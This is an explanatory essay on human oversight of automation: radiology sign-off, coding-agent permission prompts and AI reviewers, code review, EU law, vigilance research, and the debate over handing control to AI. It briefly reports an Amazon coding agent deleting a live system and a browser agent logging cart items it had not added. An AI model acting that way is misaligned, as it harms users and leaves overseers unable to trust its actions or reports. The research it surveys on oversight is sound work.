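The signature also matters for payment. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, splits the fee for a scan into a technical part, for equipment and staff, and a professional part, for a physician's interpretation and written report. Medicare does not pay the professional part for a report drafted by software alone. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and regulators have cleared most radiology software only as an aid to a doctor. An American hospital would therefore have good reason to keep its radiologists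 even if the software read scans better than they did.

AI can also make signing off riskier. In an experiment Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing something if an AI system had flagged it than if the system had missed it too.

### Systems that report without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's retinas. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues found that the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Since 2021, American clinics have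 had a billing code for this kind of automated result.

The system is limited to one narrow question, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. It also works in ordinary clinics that have no eye specialist to replace, just as a new metro line can open without drivers because it has none to replace.

Reading chest X-rays is harder to automate because they can show many different diseases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it finds normal with high confidence. Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial system for this purpose on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and published the results in 2023. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones:

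120 ÷ 1,529 ≈ 7.8% of all the X-rays

The system missed little because it left anything doubtful to a radiologist, so it would have saved them about one report in 13.

### The forecast of 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

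American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. In May, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his forecast had been too broad and that he had meant only the reading of images. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. She also cited an older study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest of their work, which included advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching, would remain if software read the images. Demand for scans was also growing.

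AI quickly got better at reading images. In September 2025, researchers tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. The best model diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 83% for experienced radiologists and 45% for trainees. Two months later, a newer model reached 51%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026.

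The strongest evidence from practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. Results published in January 2026 showed that slightly fewer women in the AI group were later diagnosed with a cancer that screening had missed. The trial removed the second radiologist from most readings, much as airlines removed the flight engineer from the cockpit, but it did not test screening without any radiologist.

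### Insurance and who pays for a mistake

Malpractice insurance gives some hospitals another reason to keep a doctor. According to Mousa, some policies cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. This explicit requirement for a person supports the liability explanation with a kind of evidence that was missing in aviation. But insurers may exclude unsupervised software because they have no record from which to price its risk, so the exclusion does not prove that they want someone to blame.

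The company that makes IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's errors and carried malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do so. If a doctor signs the report instead, the patient's claim is usually first against the doctor and the hospital, and the manufacturer can argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

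A company that deploys AI without anyone signing off on its output cannot easily disown the result. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$812. The European Union has withdrawn a proposed AI liability law, but its revised rules on defective products, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

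### How coding agents ask permission

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests programs for a developer. Some commands can delete a database or publish a password, so agents often ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before changing any file or running any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer could approve, refuse, tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command, or turn the prompts off.

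Answering every permission prompt from a coding agent is a lot of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Developers who answer permission prompts are therefore deciding on details they have mostly delegated.

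Users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so the approval rate does not show how many prompts users leave unread. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

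Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so a person who double-checked it would have added very little:

Auto mode alone: 937 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.0%

Auto mode and a person: (937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted to make auto mode the default. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

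Developers let AI agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. This is plausible, since a user who interrupts must be watching. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and a correction may come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

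In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams. Software took over the approvals, and the developer moved from being in the loop, approving actions, to being on the loop, supervising them. The agent goes back to asking a person if auto mode blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of commercial agents, criticises making users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they may hardly be able to control.

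Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they decide. Their answers depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and how well they knew the agent. The researchers recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone, and that developers be able to reject an agent's whole approach as well as a single step. Anthropic's figures support the second recommendation: users refuse 3% of individual actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, they evidently read the plans, which cover the decisions they have kept for themselves.

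### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Teams have a second chance to catch mistakes when a developer or an agent submits a "pull request", a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found no recorded review for 61%. That sounds alarming, but many of these projects may review very little of anything. In projects that had pull requests from both people and AI, the difference was much smaller:

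| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing AI's work about as often as they reviewed each other's. But about a quarter of their comments on AI's pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's.

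Reviewers may also become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code over seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 28% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, a form of automation complacency. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents had improved, approving more and commenting less would have been reasonable.

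Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, the only reviewer was often the developer who had set the agent to work. AI-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

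AI-generated code also takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

Anthropic's own developers require human review for only some code changes. Two of them described the system in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). An AI reviewer checks every pull request. For the most critical parts of Claude Code, a named owner must also approve each change by hand. For the outer parts, the AI reviewer's approval is enough. The team took more than six months to reach this arrangement, removing human review from particular files only once the AI reviewer was catching every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the change responsible to the AI reviewer's tests. Cat Wu, one of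 the two interviewed, said the team's general aim was to make human review unnecessary.

Elevator manufacturers replaced the operator's tasks one at a time in a similar way, but software teams can test a replacement on thousands of past changes before they rely on it. However, those tests contain only the kinds of mistakes somebody has already noticed.

### What European law requires of the overseer

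Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in hiring, credit and policing. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
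- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. These rules are more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they do not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

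Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Medsker and Virmani write that the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments have delayed serious enforcement until 2027–2028. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so developers who approve its commands without reading them do not violate Article 14.

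### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Some forbade decisions without human involvement, some let officials overrule the algorithm, and others required the human involvement to be "meaningful". All depended on people being able to recognise the algorithm's mistakes. The research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly could not, and that they often overruled the algorithm when it was right.

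Green also concluded from this that requiring an official to check each result makes an unreliable algorithm look safe enough for an agency to adopt. The official then takes the blame for errors, and the people who chose the algorithm avoid it. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring the agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, present evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts.

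Medsker and Virmani make a similar point about companies, calling required human review a "liability shield". One of their examples is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An Amazon coding agent, assigned to fix a fault, deleted and rebuilt a live system, which took down a service in mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. This was partly fair, since narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but the company's rule that two people approve such changes did not cover its agents.

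The best reply to Green is that oversight works in some forms and fails in others, so bad oversight should be improved. A radiologist can examine the scan independently of the software and has trained for years to do so. A patient or benefit claimant also needs someone with the power to reverse a wrong decision, even if that person would not have noticed the error without being told. Article 14 could support this view because it requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. A regulator could reject a system whose overseers keep missing its errors.

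This reply answers the claim that human oversight is hopeless, but Green's main demand, for evidence, remains valid. The Swedish screening trial provided such evidence by measuring what radiologists and AI achieved together. Anthropic's experiment tested permission prompts, and they failed. Most organisations that require someone to sign off have never run such a test.

### The dispute of November 2026

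In November 2026, AI executives were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees thought humanity would hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. These employees reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, it becomes irrational or even unethical not to let it decide. Supporters gave self-driving cars as an example.

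Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

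Executives at rival companies had already publicly opposed handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should have "the agency over the future". The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

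Amodei answered the Axios article the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if handing over power would be more efficient. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building the same kinds of products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with the criticism. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his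 earlier remarks.

The two sides' stated positions are close. Nobody named in the dispute proposed letting AI govern, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without human approval. Amodei's distinction is useful for a self-driving car, whose passenger still chooses the destination. It is harder to apply to a system that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed, because doing that task also means governing people in a small way.

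Amodei made an exception for AI that helps build its successors. He said people must keep meaningful supervision over it, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than anyone could control. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, so this supervision already depends partly on how well its engineers, and the AI reviewers they have tested, check what Claude writes.

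## Experiments on people who watch reliable machines

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments in which they repeat a task many times, change one condition and count what people miss. Case histories cannot show how the same drive or flight would have gone with a different operator, or with none. More recent experiments have put drivers and pilots in simulators, where nobody is hurt if they miss a failure.

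### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In 1948 Mackworth described a test in which servicemen watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by others, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes. People also miss more signals when signals are rarer, which is a problem for anyone watching a machine that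 seldom fails.

Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, describes experiments in which people got worse at telling a signal from the background, and others in which they only became more reluctant to report one when unsure. A reluctant observer also raises fewer false alarms, so the two kinds of decline have different effects. The review adds a simpler possibility, that people stop looking, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

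Automated driving produces a similar decline in vigilance. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) describes an experiment in which 22 young adults sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection, a hazard the car could not detect. The participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, reacted more slowly, and found the work stressful. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 60 licensed drivers, whose accuracy fell by 7% to 21%. Even in the first ten minutes, they identified at most 88% of hazards.

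A long manual drive might have dulled their attention just as much. A later experiment by Greenlee's group, cited in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), compared manual and automated driving. Manual drivers did as well at the end as at the start. Those in the automated car raised more false alarms over time and got worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, so reluctance to respond cannot explain their decline. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Their performance on a detection task also declined more when the car was driving.

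Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for about ten minutes by hand and ten with automation, then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards along the road. People looked at more billboards, and remembered more of them, when the automation was on.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is a separate reason why people miss failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched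 between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied.

That last result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since vigilance should fail when people do nothing but monitor. The sessions were short, though, and the automatic system missed malfunctions far more often than one on a metro or an airliner would. The experiment does suggest that complacency is partly a way of dividing attention. People with other work to do pay less attention to a machine that seems reliable. A developer answering an AI agent's permission prompts while writing something else and a pilot talking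 on the radio are both in that position.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the skills they needed to take over. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Each pilot flew with different combinations of automatic systems switched off, beside a copilot who did as asked but offered no advice.

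The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills. With both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities during arrivals. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with 8% on autopilot. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires than with handling the controls. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had practised it lately. Without the flight management computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, and the average error in those cases was nearly 4,700 feet. The researchers also disabled the warnings and made instruments fail to test whether the pilots would notice. One fault was a blockage that made every airspeed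 reading wrong, much like the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with these faults than with the controls.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more did worse on the thinking tasks. This may mean that following the automation's work closely preserves the skill, or weaker navigators might simply daydream more.

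Two other studies are less reassuring about pilots' manual flying skills. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who may land only two or three times a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

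The results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots drifted on average. A pilot's flying can become less precise long before it produces errors that big. Part of the long-haul pilots' trouble also came from making few landings, and they would make few even without an autopilot.

### Taking back control

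In most takeover experiments, researchers sound an alarm and time how long the driver takes to resume control. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take over in a simulator without any emergency, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

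People can take over quickly and still perform badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. *When Context Dominates* (2026) found that the type of hazard affected drivers' visible behavior most, and that a driver could seem to cope while under heavy mental strain. An average reaction time is therefore a weak basis for a rule like the one for small aircraft, which assumes a pilot can react to an autopilot fault within three seconds.

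The Tempe crash involved a different kind of failure, in which the car gave no useful warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study of such silent failures, in which the automated car steered towards a motorcycle and would hit it unless the driver stepped in. But the researchers staged a failure in every automated drive and told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions. The participants were therefore much better prepared than a driver whose car has behaved perfectly for a year. Experimenters can hardly avoid this problem, because giving participants that experience would take a year of driving.

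### Whether a person improves on the AI

If the machine is good, the useful comparison is between the machine with a person and the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The AI in those experiments is now old, and with better AI, adding a person lowers the score on more tasks.

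The choice of measure also affects the result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief disturbances in recordings of people's sleep. With AI help, they were typically no better than the AI alone at marking individual disturbances. But when they checked the AI's marks and could see the basis for them, they often beat it on the total counts that doctors use. Some specialists followed the AI closely enough to accept its false alarms, and others ignored most of its help.

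An AI agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because a mistake can occur in any of dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an AI agent that uses a web browser. In one task, people used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the person could read every step and correct the plan. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held two. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

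*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory X-ray experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person's corrections of others' mistakes made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments. Once, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. The person also made mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which an agent caught. There was no run without the person for comparison, and the counts cannot include errors that everyone missed.

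### When a monitor does harm

A monitor who catches some failures sounds better than none, but people also interfere when the machine is right. Suppose that a machine fails once in 10,000 tasks, and that a monitor catches 30% of the failures in time to prevent any harm. In a million tasks:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 failures

100 × 30% = 30 caught, leaving 70

Whether the monitor helps then depends on how often they wrongly intervene and how much harm each wrong intervention does. In the table, one unit of harm equals the harm from one uncaught failure, and the total with no monitor is 100.

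| Wrong interventions | Number in a million tasks | Total harm if each is as bad as a failure | Total harm if each is a hundredth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 80 | 70.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 170 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 80 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,070 | 170 |

If a wrong intervention is as bad as a failure, the monitor does more harm than good when the rate of wrong interventions exceeds about one in 33,000. If it is a hundredth as bad, the limit is about one in 330. Stopping a metro train needlessly mostly causes delay, so an attendant who intervenes too readily can still be worth having. Swerving needlessly at freeway speed, or holding fire when the missile is real, may be as bad as the failure the monitor was trying to prevent.

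Now suppose that engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, so that it fails 10 times in a million tasks instead of 100. The monitor still catches 30 percent of the failures and still intervenes wrongly once in 100,000 tasks, or 10 times in a million. If each wrong intervention is as bad as a failure, the monitor used to cut the total harm from 100 to 80 but now raises it from 10 to 17.

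The example leaves out wages and treats the two rates as separate, though they are linked. A monitor who intervenes at the slightest doubt will catch more failures but also make more needless interventions. One who wrongly steps in once in 1,000 tasks is right in only about 30 of 1,030 interventions, and will probably learn to hold back. The National Academies chapter suggests that some of the decline seen in vigilance experiments comes from people adjusting sensibly to how rare the signals are. Accident records are little help in estimating the rate of wrong interventions, because a needless stop is not usually an accident.

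### Remedies that researchers have tested

Mackworth found that telling people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how they were doing restored their performance. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Breaks are therefore the best-supported remedy, and they are easy to arrange wherever someone else can take over the watch. Feedback is harder to provide on a machine that hardly ever fails, unless managers stage failures.

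Giving the watcher something else to do can also help, though the choice of task matters. In *Boring But Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) showed 117 people a 45-minute video of automated driving and asked them to spot dangerous vehicles. One group had an extra task related to driving, another had one unrelated to driving, and a third had none. Performance declined least in the group with the unrelated task. Mishler and Chen recommend occasional short breaks of this kind. Parasuraman and colleagues, however, found that other work makes people miss failures. The difference may be that brief, occasional tasks refresh attention, while continuous ones compete for it.

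*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reviews studies in which train drivers learned to respond automatically to alerters and similar devices in the cab, and kept responding correctly while their awareness of the situation declined. The devices can detect a driver who has collapsed, but are much less useful for detecting one whose attention has drifted.

Practice is the obvious remedy for fading skills, and the difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots suggests that it works, but it can be hard to get. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of about two dozen airlines in which respondents said that many carriers discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers aboard. Pilots also avoid it because they fear that the airline's monitoring software will flag small deviations.

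Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. The added confidence is more worrying, because people who are confident that the agent is right have less reason to check its work again.

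Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Most of this follows from the older research, but the measures still need to be tested together.

Another option is not to ask people to supervise reliable machines. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the recommendations in influential studies into six groups. Around 70% or more of the studies advised supporting the supervisor's understanding of the system or making better use of information from the surroundings. Fewer than 5% advised avoiding the supervisory role. These figures measure what researchers recommend,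 not what works, and researchers who study supervisors may be reluctant to recommend eliminating the role.

### Blame and willingness to ride

Experiments can also test the explanations based on liability and trust. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Either a person or a machine was driving, and the other could step in. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

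This is good evidence for part of Elish's argument, since participants blamed the machine less when a human had also erred. But the people in the stories had a real chance to prevent the crash, so the experiment does not show that the public would blame someone with only nominal control. Jurors also hear far more evidence than a short description contains.

Surveys usually find that most people would rather have a person in charge. In 2017 the bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a flight without a pilot, and 54% said they were unlikely to, while 17% said they were likely to. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Few of those drivers can have ridden in a self-driving car, and nobody in the UBS survey had flown on a pilotless airliner.

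Xu and colleagues (2018), in *What Drives People to Accept Automated Vehicles?*, questioned 300 students before and after a ride in an automated car. After the ride, the students trusted the car more and thought it more useful. But this type of car needs a person ready to take over, so they experienced automated driving only with someone there. To find out whether passengers want an operator, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a ride without one.
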